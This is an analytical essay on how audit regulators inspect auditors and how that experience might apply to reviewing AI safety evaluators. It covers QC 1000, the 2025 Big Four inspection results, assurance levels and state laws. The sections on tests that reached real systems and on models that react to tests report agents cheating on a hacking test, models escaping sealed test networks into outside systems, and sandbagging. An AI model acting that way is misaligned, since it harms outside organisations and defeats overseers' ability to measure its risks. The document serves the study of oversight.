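The new inspections will depend on a quality control standard called QC 1000, which replaces rules that the profession wrote for itself almost 30 years earlier. Under the version the SEC approved in 2024, each firm must identify the risks to its audits and design a system to deal with them. Every year it must evaluate that system and send the PCAOB a report certified by senior people at the firm. Firms that audit more than 100 issuers also had to appoint at least one person able to exercise independent judgment about the system.

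QC 1000 was due to take effect in December 2025, but the PCAOB delayed it. Logothetis then asked for comments on which of its requirements were unnecessary and wanted to bring it closer to the international standard (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). In June 2026 the board proposed dropping several requirements, including the outside evaluator at the largest firms (Corso, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, 2026). The SEC approved amendments to QC 1000 on 2 November (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*).

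The objection to relying on a firm's evaluation of its own quality control is that the firm under inspection prepares the evidence. It chooses which of its audits to check, grades them, and writes the report. Inspectors criticise auditors for relying on evidence they haven't tested, and would make the same mistake if they accepted the firm's report without testing it.

The KPMG scandal shows that the objection applies in practice. The people who obtained the lists worked in the national office that ran KPMG's quality control. As cover, they used one of its monitoring programmes, which KPMG had promoted to regulators as proof that the firm was improving. The firm's training records would also have misled an inspector, because they showed passes for people who had copied the answers. But part of the system worked, because a partner's suspicion reached management and management reported it.

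Firms' own evidence can still be useful if inspectors test it. Suppose a firm with 2,000 audits tells the PCAOB that 100 are weak and 1,900 are sound, but 95 (5%) of the "sound" audits are deficient. If inspectors choose 48 audits from the weak list and 16 from the sound list, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 will be deficient, in which case the firm's assessment will look accurate. With 60 audits from the sound list, the chance falls to about 5%. Bloomberg Law reported that Logothetis's approach could mean more inspections, but that would help only if enough of them covered audits the firm had called sound.

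### Kramer's doubts about the 2025 results

The 2025 inspections, whose results came out under the new board, are the best available test of whether the PCAOB has become more lenient. Kramer finds the Big Four's results implausibly good. Their deficiency rate fell to 8%, while the trend since 2022 pointed to 17%, or 14% if he leaves out 2022. He would have expected progress to slow as the rate approached zero.

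Kramer also noticed that the four firms' reports, which had all carried the same date a year earlier, came out on three different dates in 2026. The Deloitte and KPMG reports were dated 21 May, PwC's was three weeks later, and EY's was almost nine weeks later. The time new board members needed to learn the job would not explain why they could approve two reports in May but not the others. Kramer thinks it more likely that some firms challenged findings in their draft reports and persuaded the board to remove them. He considers a successful appeal to the SEC possible but less likely, because the board would normally have published a redacted report during the appeal, and none appeared.

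EY had both the largest improvement and the latest report. Logothetis and his chief of staff used to work at EY, and so did the SEC's chief accountant, who can decide firms' appeals. Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about EY, though he does not claim that any of them intervened.

He admits that his theory involves "piling one speculation on top of another", but he thinks it is even more speculative to assume that all four firms improved massively at the same time.

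| Firm | Date of report | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 | Probability of a change this large by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21 May 2026 | 9 of 63 | 3 of 64 | 6% |
| KPMG | 21 May 2026 | 13 of 64 | 8 of 64 | 23% |
| PwC | 12 June 2026 | 10 of 64 | 6 of 64 | 29% |
| EY | 22 July 2026 | 18 of 64 | 3 of 64 | 0.03% |

The report dates are weak evidence. Deloitte had the same final deficiency rate as EY, and its report was one of the first two. EY's later date could mean that it disputed some findings, but it might have been right about some of them. EY has complained openly that inspectors fault audits whose opinions have enough support. The published reports do not show whether EY disputed any findings.

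For the theory to hold, the board or the SEC would also have had to remove every Part I.A deficiency from about 16 to 24 audits to lower the Big Four's deficiency rate from the trend of 14% or 17% to 8%.

### What the odds for EY can establish

Kramer puts the odds that EY improved by chance at 1 in 6,000. He had Claude, an AI model, do the calculation and checked it himself. Readers can repeat it by applying a standard test for comparing two proportions to EY's counts, which Accounting Today reported.

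EY had 18 deficient audits out of 64 in 2024 (28.1%) and 3 out of 64 in 2025 (4.7%), a difference of 23.4 percentage points. If the true rate was the same in both years, the best estimate of it is the combined rate, 21 out of 128, or 16.4%. With that rate and two samples of 64, luck alone would typically produce a difference of about 6.5 points, which is the standard error:

√(0.164 × 0.836 × (1/64 + 1/64)) ≈ 0.065

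The actual difference was 3.6 times as large. A fall of that size would happen by luck about once in 5,800 tries, which agrees with Kramer's figure. Counting rises as well as falls, as is usual, gives about 1 in 2,900. Kramer chose EY because it had changed the most, and a change this large could have happened by luck at any of the Big Four, so a fair figure is closer to 1 in 700, which still makes luck a very poor explanation.

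For the Big Four together, the count fell from 50 of 255 to 20 of 256. The same test gives odds of about 1 in 9,000 that this happened by chance, compared with Kramer's 1 in 14,000. EY accounts for half of the fall. The combined rate at the other three firms fell from 17% to 9%, which would happen by chance about once in 50 tries. So even if EY received favours, they would not explain the sizeable improvement at the other three firms.

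The odds of 1 in 6,000 are evidence that something changed at EY or at the PCAOB, and they are equally strong evidence for either. The test treats each year's audits as random draws of equal difficulty, judged by the same standard, and checks whether the share of deficient ones changed by more than luck would allow. It would reject luck if EY's auditors did better work, but also if inspectors chose easier audits or overlooked faults that they would have reported in 2024.

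### The firms' explanation and the timing

EY called 2025 its best inspection ever and credited its $1 billion investment in technology and staff. It had expanded its use of AI and data analysis and redesigned its audits so that teams spend more time on matters that require judgment. EY's explanation is plausible, but the firm has not published evidence that connects the spending to particular improvements, such as fewer deficiencies in the audits where teams used the new tools first.

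The timing suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. The Big Four's deficiency rate had already begun to fall in the 2024 inspections, under the previous board. In September 2025, four months before the SEC appointed the new board, Botic told Thomson Reuters that the PCAOB could say "with certainty" that it expected rates at the six largest firms to fall again. The new members therefore could not have caused the decline he was describing, but they could have made it larger, because they approved the final reports.

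The timing does not rule out that inspectors had become more lenient on their own. By September 2025 the House had voted to abolish the PCAOB, and inspectors who feared for its future might have hesitated over borderline findings, though no public evidence shows that any did.

Results at other firms are a problem for both sides. The rate also fell steeply at the smaller US firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. Neither EY's billion-dollar investment nor a policy of favouring the politically influential Big Four can explain that fall. A general softening of standards would explain it, but should also have lowered the rate at the big networks' foreign members, where it rose slightly. US audits probably did improve, perhaps partly because firms had spent several years fixing what inspectors had criticised, and leniency may have added to a fall already under way.

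In an August 2026 post, Kramer criticised the PCAOB for saying nothing about the improvement, when it had published a staff study with the previous year's results. The staff report of October 2026 partly addresses his criticism, although the board was still studying the causes of the improvement.

### Records that could separate the explanations

The PCAOB could settle part of the question by publishing how many audits received a comment form each year and how many of those ended up in Part I.A. Suppose inspectors wrote comment forms on 70 Big Four audits in 2024, and 50 of those audits ended up in Part I.A. If they wrote forms on 30 audits in 2025 and 20 ended up in Part I.A, the inspectors had seen fewer problems. If they wrote forms on 70 audits again but only 20 ended up in Part I.A, the drop happened later, when firms objected and the PCAOB's leaders decided what to publish.

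These counts would not show whether the inspectors had become more lenient before writing the forms. To test for that, a separate team could review files from both years by the same standard, without knowing the first inspectors' decisions. With about 130 Big Four files from each year, the team would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in the deficiency rate from 20% to 8%. Firms must keep their workpapers for at least seven years, so the files will be available into the 2030s. A similar fall in the team's results would mean that the audits had improved, while an unchanged rate would mean that the inspectors had become more lenient.

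Kramer suggests that two groups could get some of the answers sooner. The audit committees of the Big Four's clients can ask their auditor whether its draft inspection report contained findings that the final report omits, and can request the comment forms and any letters in which the firm challenged them. Congress could ask the board how each member voted on changes to the drafts, and whether former EY partners took part in decisions about EY.

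The PCAOB and the SEC may be unable to clear up the matter voluntarily even if nothing improper happened, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the inspection process confidential. The Act exempts information presented in a "public proceeding". Kramer thinks this covers a congressional hearing, but no court has ruled on the point.

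## Who reviews AI safety evidence and who would inspect the reviewers

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and decide what safeguards the models need. A few nonprofits, government institutes and commercial firms review the evidence behind those decisions. Some reviewers gained much closer access to developers in 2026, but no law or pledge yet clearly gives anyone the job of inspecting the reviewers' work.

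### The reviewers and what they can see

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are small groups that look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour in the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test some models before release. The consulting firm Accenture joined the field in 2026.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes AI safety reviews as of December 2025. Most reviewers could only send the model requests and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. A few, mainly the government institutes, also saw internal documents and the model's written reasoning. Reviews were one-off, and companies often changed their systems afterwards without letting the reviewer look again. The contracts were usually confidential, and some companies did not name their reviewers.

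Outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a developer may have used the model internally for months by then. The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and testers can't assess those by testing the model alone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside the companies, but its argument about timing is sound.

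Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went furthest towards this kind of access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, by default, the design of the models. Anthropic fears that design details could leak, because reviewers may also work for its competitors.

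### Who pays and who controls publication

Most reviewers are nonprofits, and nobody has settled how to fund them as demand grows. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its review, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that reviewers working inside a developer should have no other significant business with it. Arthur Andersen had the same conflict at Enron, which paid it for consulting as well as auditing.

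Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. This would remove the fee, but the reviewers would still partly depend on Anthropic, because it could refuse to renew a critical reviewer's access. A reviewer whose work and reputation depend on inside access could fear losing it as much as an auditor fears losing a client.

A developer that controls publication can also hide an unwelcome result. Anthropic has three tiers of reviewer, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Reviewers in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only reviewer in the top tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but can require it to remove information in narrow categories the two agreed on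 in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has promised similar access, but its plans were less advanced in October 2026, when it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, a reviewer who relies on interviews will learn less if employees think talking is risky.

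### Which evidence comes from the developer

Anthropic wrote a sabotage risk report assessing the danger that a model might deliberately undermine the people using it, and METR reviewed the report. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first to reach AAL-1, the lowest of their four proposed "AI Assurance Levels." Their rating is not fully independent, since three of the paper's co-authors work at METR.

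An AAL-1 review combines evidence from both sides:

| Question | What the developer supplies | What the reviewer produces |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do something dangerous? | Several versions of the model, with safety filters that the reviewer can switch off | Results of the reviewer's own private tests |
| Do the safeguards work? | An overview of the safeguards and a few internal documents | A limited number of attempts to get past them |
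| Who makes safety decisions? | An organisation chart and a list of key staff | Interviews with some of those staff |
| How did the company train the model? | Written statements | Very little, because the reviewer mostly accepts the statements |

The private tests are the strongest evidence here because the company does not choose the questions. It does supply the model, however, and if that version has stricter safeguards than the one its customers use, accurate test results will lead to the wrong conclusion. An auditor who draws a sample from an incomplete inventory listing has the same problem.

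A review can also be right about one system and misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens:

- The reviewer examines the best-known product, while a riskier model is in use elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the review.
- Each part of a system is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still cause harm when software links many of its actions into one long task.
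- The public product is secure, but an intruder could steal the model from the company's internal computers and run it without any safeguards.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The levels rank reviews by how much the reviewer must take on trust from the company. Higher levels require more access, time and money. Brundage and colleagues give the cost estimates with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | What the reviewer still takes on trust | What the review can miss | Estimated cost |
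|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving | Hidden training and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring equipment works | Deception by people who have tampered with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
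| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Very little | Methods of cheating that the designers have never seen | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company says it has trained only one powerful model this year and that the model cannot plan a serious cyberattack. An AAL-1 reviewer would spend a few weeks trying to get the model to plan one, and would accept the company's claim that there is no other powerful model. An AAL-2 reviewer would also repeat some of the company's own tests, read the records of the decision to release the model, and check statistically that the model under review is the one customers use. This reviewer could still miss a second model that the company kept secret.

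At AAL-3, the reviewer would account for the company's computing power. If training the known model took 70% of it and serving customers took 20%, the reviewer would ask what happened to the other 10%. At AAL-4, the reviewer would not trust the usage records either, and would rely on hardware that reveals tampering, unannounced inspections, and several separate teams. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to the verification of arms control treaties.

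They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year, while AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. On its published terms, METR's new access at Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1, because the team works inside the company and can question its staff. It falls short of AAL-3, which lets a reviewer examine any system and see inside every model.

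The levels describe what a reviewer could find with a given amount of access, not how well it did the work. A careless team with full access could miss a problem that a good team would catch from outside. An inspector would therefore have to check both whether the reviewer claimed the right level and whether it ran the tests that level requires.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, tests of models' hacking skills harmed outside organisations. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments meant to be sealed off, and then entered other organisations' real systems.

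These were failures of testing as well as of the models. A sealed environment lets a model attack imitation targets without hurting anyone, but if one internet connection stays open, the model can attack real ones. Any reviewer who runs such tests could make this mistake, and the final report might not reveal it. A report could state that a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks without mentioning that nobody checked the network first. An inspector would need to see how the tester closed the network, whether anyone tried to break out of it before the test began, and who watched the test while it ran.

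METR examined the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another research group, and by October it was investigating the incidents at Anthropic. It has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year. If METR had to consider whether those reviews should have caught a weakness, it would be judging its own work. It may do so honestly, but someone else would be better placed to judge.

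### An audit oversight board

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a board to oversee AI auditors four years before these incidents. The paper mainly covers software that makes decisions about people, such as which job applicants to interview. In one of its examples, HireVue, which sells such software, hired an auditor, controlled the scope of the audit, and handled all public communication about the results. The auditor read the documents for only one of the company's assessments and did not independently test its data or models.

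Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes, in fields from organic food to nursing homes. In every third-party scheme where the company chose and paid its auditor, an official body had to accredit the auditor. AI auditors faced no such requirement. Raji and colleagues concluded that if the company also sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and little happens after the audit, an outside audit may be no better than the company's own.

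Raji and colleagues cite the PCAOB in support of a board that would monitor AI auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. The board could be part of a public agency or a separate public-interest body. It could make companies change auditors periodically, discipline auditors who break the rules, and ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues also see benefits in letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

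In a study of almost 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before, which favours rotating auditors. But rotation also loses what an auditor has learned about a client, and a new reviewer might need months to understand how a large AI company stores its data. The case for training and checking auditors is clearer. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

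The proposal does not specify how the board would inspect an individual audit. "Monitoring" could mean reading an auditor's files, as PCAOB inspectors do, or only handling complaints and checking credentials.

### An "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to review AI developers, and a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to oversee those organisations. They doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they do not want a single institution to hold too much power over AI. Governments would still approve the nonprofit's standards. Like the PCAOB, the nonprofit could pay more than government salaries.

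The new body would set minimum standards, check whether reviewers meet them, and publish analysis of the market. It could accredit reviewers and withdraw accreditation. For serious violations, it could fine a reviewer or refer the case for enforcement. At AAL-3, it would also receive the full, unredacted reports and could inspect the review itself.

One suggested inspection method is to have a separate reviewer, with the same access, redo the work. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, this would be a stronger check than reading a file, but it would cost more. If reviewers completed 20 AAL-2 reviews a year at $1 million each, repeating four would cost about $4 million. Developers would also have to let a second team into their systems, which increases the risk of leaks.

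The proposal includes little detail on who would pay for the new body, except that it should have several sources of funding. Under the proposal, several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could take over the board, and many members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Governments would first have to agree on standards and on who enforces them, which would be difficult.

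Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 towards reviewers being paid by someone other than the company under review, or at least not directly by it, and they would require this at AAL-3. In the meantime, reviewers would find it hard to meet limits on income from any one client, which in other fields are typically 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A reviewer whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each. It would need at least seven such clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be that many.

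Brundage and colleagues also recognise that new standards could do harm. If the body scored reviewers on a fixed list of tests, reviewers would have a reason to concentrate on that list even after the models had developed new abilities. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standards with lasting goals that allow the methods to change. This would make an inspector's job harder, because a reviewer could defend almost any omission as a choice of method.

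Until a law creates such a body, they recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent groups to study the quality of audits and report at least quarterly. These groups could not force a reviewer to open its files, but they could, for example, give two reviewers the same evidence and compare their conclusions. They could also check reports against AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations that calls for disclosing who did the review, what it covered, and any limits on access and publication.

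### Voluntary pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon endorsed the idea. Later that month, the leading US developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

These pledges cover the review of developers but do not commit anyone to inspecting the reviewers. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a public authority, while METR works under an agreement with Anthropic. METR's right to object to redactions would let readers learn if Anthropic had removed too much from a report, but it would not show them whether METR had done enough testing.

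### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier developers' safety practices when its governor signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. From 2028, these companies must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. A $1 million AAL-2 review would equal about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of them.

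Each company must publish a redacted summary of the audit. The full report goes to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The main duties the article lists do not include inspecting the auditor's work. Officials can read the auditor's conclusions, but without the auditor's records they cannot tell whether it tested the company's claims or repeated them.

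OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and big international accounting firms could do the work. The summary of Bramwell (2026), *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says instead that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Didech may be right that enough firms will offer the service by 2028, but that would not answer TechNet's objection. Without a common standard, two capable firms could disagree about whether the same company had complied.

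### California's register of auditors

California regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register with a state agency from 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days later, Newsom ordered the state to move some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

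To register, an auditor must describe its services, qualifications and procedures. It may not audit its own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the company within the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations" with state credentials. A developer has some incentive to use an auditor even when not required to, because an audit can help reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm.

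Registration identifies the auditor and records what it promises to do, but it doesn't show whether the auditor did enough work on a particular audit. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, three years longer than US accounting firms must keep their workpapers. An inspector would therefore have records to review, but it is unclear whether the state will use them to check audit quality.

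Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on the legislation, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him by November 2026 on two further steps the state could take: requiring evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and setting standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit. Without such standards, an inspector would have no agreed basis for finding an audit deficient.

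## How far the PCAOB's experience applies to AI safety review

AI safety reviewers face much the same conflicts of interest as auditors, so the reasons for inspecting auditors largely apply to them too. The PCAOB's methods are harder to transfer because they depend on three things AI safety review lacks: detailed standards, thousands of broadly similar audits, and accounts that stay the same while someone checks them.

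### What the two fields have in common

AI developers usually choose their reviewers and decide whether to invite them back. Rif Saurous, of the reviewer METR, told a California Senate hearing that reviewers are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be careful because they want developers to "let us back in".

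This pressure may be stronger in AI safety review than in auditing. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to hire another, because it must publish audited accounts. Until the Illinois audit requirement begins in 2028, a US developer that falls out with its reviewer can go without one. Research cited by Raji and colleagues found that car owners, who could choose where to have their emissions tested, were much less likely to return to a station that had given them a bad result.

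Reviewers also depend on evidence from the company under review. Raji and colleagues describe a study which found that the accounting firm PwC missed several major violations in its monitoring, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. An AI developer could do the same by choosing which engineers a reviewer meets.

In both fields the working files are confidential, and outsiders see only a conclusion. If a reviewer reports no serious risk in a model, a hospital reading the report cannot tell whether the reviewer worked for two days or two months. An investor reading a clean audit opinion has the same problem.

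AI reviewers have one advantage over auditors because they can get some of their evidence from their own tests. Unlike an auditor, who cannot make last year's sales happen again, a reviewer can put the same request to a model a thousand times and record every answer.

### Few settled standards

When PCAOB inspectors fault an audit, they cite the paragraph of the standard that the auditor breached. According to Brundage and colleagues, no generally accepted criteria for the most capable AI systems are detailed enough to be cited this way. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a newsletter article from February 2026, noted that the United States had no safety or security standards for these models. It argued against imposing any yet, because policymakers probably could not design good ones. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the White House accord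 of September 2026 promises outside auditors but does not set technical standards for them or name an agency to supervise them.

*What boards should demand from AI* (Legara, 2026) describes one existing standard, ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from July 2025 for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. An inspector could use it to check whether a reviewer has competent staff. But it covers how to certify a company's procedures, and a reviewer deciding how hard to push a model towards a cyberattack needs something more specific. Auditors who register in California will have to submit an operating procedure that refers to such standards, according to Mondaq, so each will to some extent write its own rules.

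Suppose one reviewer spends three days trying to get a model to help design a dangerous virus, and another spends three weeks. Both fail, and both report a low risk. An inspector might think three days was too short, but could not point to a rule the first reviewer broke. The reviewer could call this a difference of opinion, as audit firms often do when inspectors criticize them, and would have a stronger case than the firms do.

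An inspector could still check whether the reviewer did what its report describes. If reviewers wrote down their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, an inspector could compare the work with that plan. This would catch a reviewer who dropped an awkward test, but it wouldn't catch a plan that was too easy from the start.

California may fill part of the gap. A November 2026 state report, written with advice from four outside experts, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would first have to pass these proposals.

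### Models that change and models that react to tests

A company's annual accounts cover a year that has ended, but a developer can change an AI model after it has been reviewed. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make a review misleading within days or weeks. Auditors use materiality to decide which errors matter, but AI reviewers have not agreed on how large a change to a model should trigger a new review.

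The PCAOB publishes its findings about a year and a half after the audit opinion, which would be far too slow for AI safety review. Hyperdimensional put the interval between new models at three to four months, so a developer could release four to six newer models before an inspector's report on the first one came out.

Models may also behave differently when someone tests them. Brundage and colleagues list several ways this can make a test misleading, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly and so stays below a safety threshold. Managers can lie to a financial auditor, but records such as invoices stay the same when the auditor reads them.

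Repeating a reviewer's test may not show an inspector whether the result was right. If a model hides an ability from the reviewer, it may also hide it from an inspector who runs the same test, and both would get the same wrong result. The inspector would need different tests or access to the model's internal workings. Developers would also have to keep the test questions out of the model's training data. Reviewers can put distinctive text in their test files to help detect later whether a developer trained a model on them.

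### Severe harms and no equivalent of a restatement

California law defines a catastrophic AI risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage, according to CalMatters. Such events should be rare, which makes it hard to judge whether reviews prevent them. If poor reviews allowed one disaster every 20 years on average, there would still be about a 60% chance of a decade without one.

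Researchers such as Aobdia can compare inspection findings with restatements because auditing has enough restatements to study. An AI inspector would have no comparable way to test whether its findings were meaningful.

Incident reports are the nearest substitute. The governor's office refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, so there are enough smaller failures to count. California developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the November report recommends cutting that to 48 hours.

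Before treating an incident as evidence of a bad review, the inspector would have to check what the latest review had concluded about that risk, because the reviewer may have warned the developer about it. If a model broke out of a test network that a reviewer had called secure, that would be good evidence of a faulty review, much as a restatement is evidence of a faulty audit.

### Too few reviews for a meaningful rate

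Only six companies signed the White House accord, so even if each commissioned several reviews a year, an inspector would have few to examine from any one reviewer. The second row of this table is an illustration.

| | Deficient | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's audits, 2025 inspection | 3 of 64 | 5% | About 1% to 13% |
| An AI reviewer's work | 1 of 5 | 20% | About 1% to 72% |

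The interval gives the range of underlying deficiency rates that fit the result reasonably well. If 72% of the AI reviewer's work were deficient in the long run, an inspector who looked at five reviews would still find at most one deficient about 2.5% of the time. If the rate were only 0.5%, the inspector would find at least one deficient about 2.5% of the time. An inspector who finds one deficient review in five therefore can't tell whether the reviewer's work is rarely or usually deficient.

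The calculation treats the inspected reviews as a random sample of the reviewer's work. If the reviewer did only five reviews that year and the inspector examined them all, 20% would be the exact rate for that year, but it would be no more useful for predicting the next year's rate.

Comparing reviewers would be no easier. Suppose a second reviewer had three deficient reviews out of five. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide between two equally careful reviewers about half the time. To estimate a deficiency rate of 20% to within ten percentage points, an inspector would need about 60 reviews. At 20 reviews a year, that would take three years, and by then the models, the tests and probably the staff would have changed.

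Published deficiency rates would also give reviewers an incentive to protect their records by declining the riskiest models. An inspector would do better to describe each fault and say whether it could have changed the reviewer's conclusion.

### How many faults a second check would catch

Suppose that AI developers' systems contain 100 serious faults and reviewers miss 30 of them. An inspector then checks the reviews and misses half of those 30. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate.

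If reviewers miss 30 of 100 faults, an inspector with a 50% miss rate catches 15 of those 30, provided its errors are independent of the reviewers'. The joint miss rate is then 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%. Independence means that faults the reviewers missed are no harder than any others for the inspector to find. That would require the inspector to have its own access and use different methods.

An inspector who sees only the reviewer's file will do worse. The file may show that the reviewer skipped a test, but it will not show a second model that the developer never disclosed. Suppose the reviewer misses 30 of 100 faults, 20 of those 30 leave no trace in the file, and the inspector catches half of the other ten. The inspector finds five, so 25 faults remain and the joint miss rate is 25%.

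The share of reviews the inspector examines matters even more. If it picks one in ten at random, those reviews will contain only about three of the 30 missed faults.

| Inspection | Caught by the inspector | Still missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 |
| All reviews, independent errors | 15 | 15 |
| All reviews, file only | 5 | 25 |
| One review in ten, independent errors | 1.5 | 28.5 |
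| One review in ten, file only | 0.5 | 29.5 |

With one review in ten inspected, even an inspector with full access would reduce the miss rate by only 1.5 percentage points. But if the prospect of inspection made reviewers more careful in every review, they might miss 20 faults instead of 30. The inspector would then catch one of the 20, leaving 19. The reviewers' greater care would account for ten of the 11 additional faults caught, and the inspector for one.

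Inspection could also make reviewers less careful, because someone else might check their work. If their own miss rate rose from 30% to 32%, the joint miss rate would be 30.4%, slightly worse than with no inspector. This is a realistic danger, because auditors did reduce their effort after a clean inspection.

In auditing, the benefit of inspections seems to have come mainly from firms correcting the faults that inspectors described. An inspector of AI safety reviewers would therefore have to explain its criticisms in enough detail for the reviewers to improve, and check later whether they had.

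### Reading files or repeating tests

PCAOB inspectors have to work from files, but an inspector of AI safety reviewers could also rerun a reviewer's tests, provided the developer kept a copy of the exact version of the model the reviewer tested.

Even a simple repeat can go wrong. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model in the middle of an evaluation, or substitute a weaker version when their computers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. Small differences in setup can also change the results. If the second team got a different answer, the inspector would first have to check whether both teams had tested the same model with the same setup.

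Files remain useful for questions that no test can answer, such as why the reviewer left out a risk, whom it interviewed, and whether the developer asked it to soften a conclusion. Reading them also costs little enough that an inspector could cover all 20 reviews in a year and still spend most of its budget on repeating selected tests. PCAOB inspectors, by comparison, see around 3% of a large firm's audits. The Gujarat experiment gives some support for repeating measurements where possible.

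### Choosing what to inspect

The audit record supports selecting some work by risk and some at random. There are so few AI reviews that the inspector could read every file and repeat a random selection of tests, along with the most important ones, such as those on a new model's hacking skills, every time.

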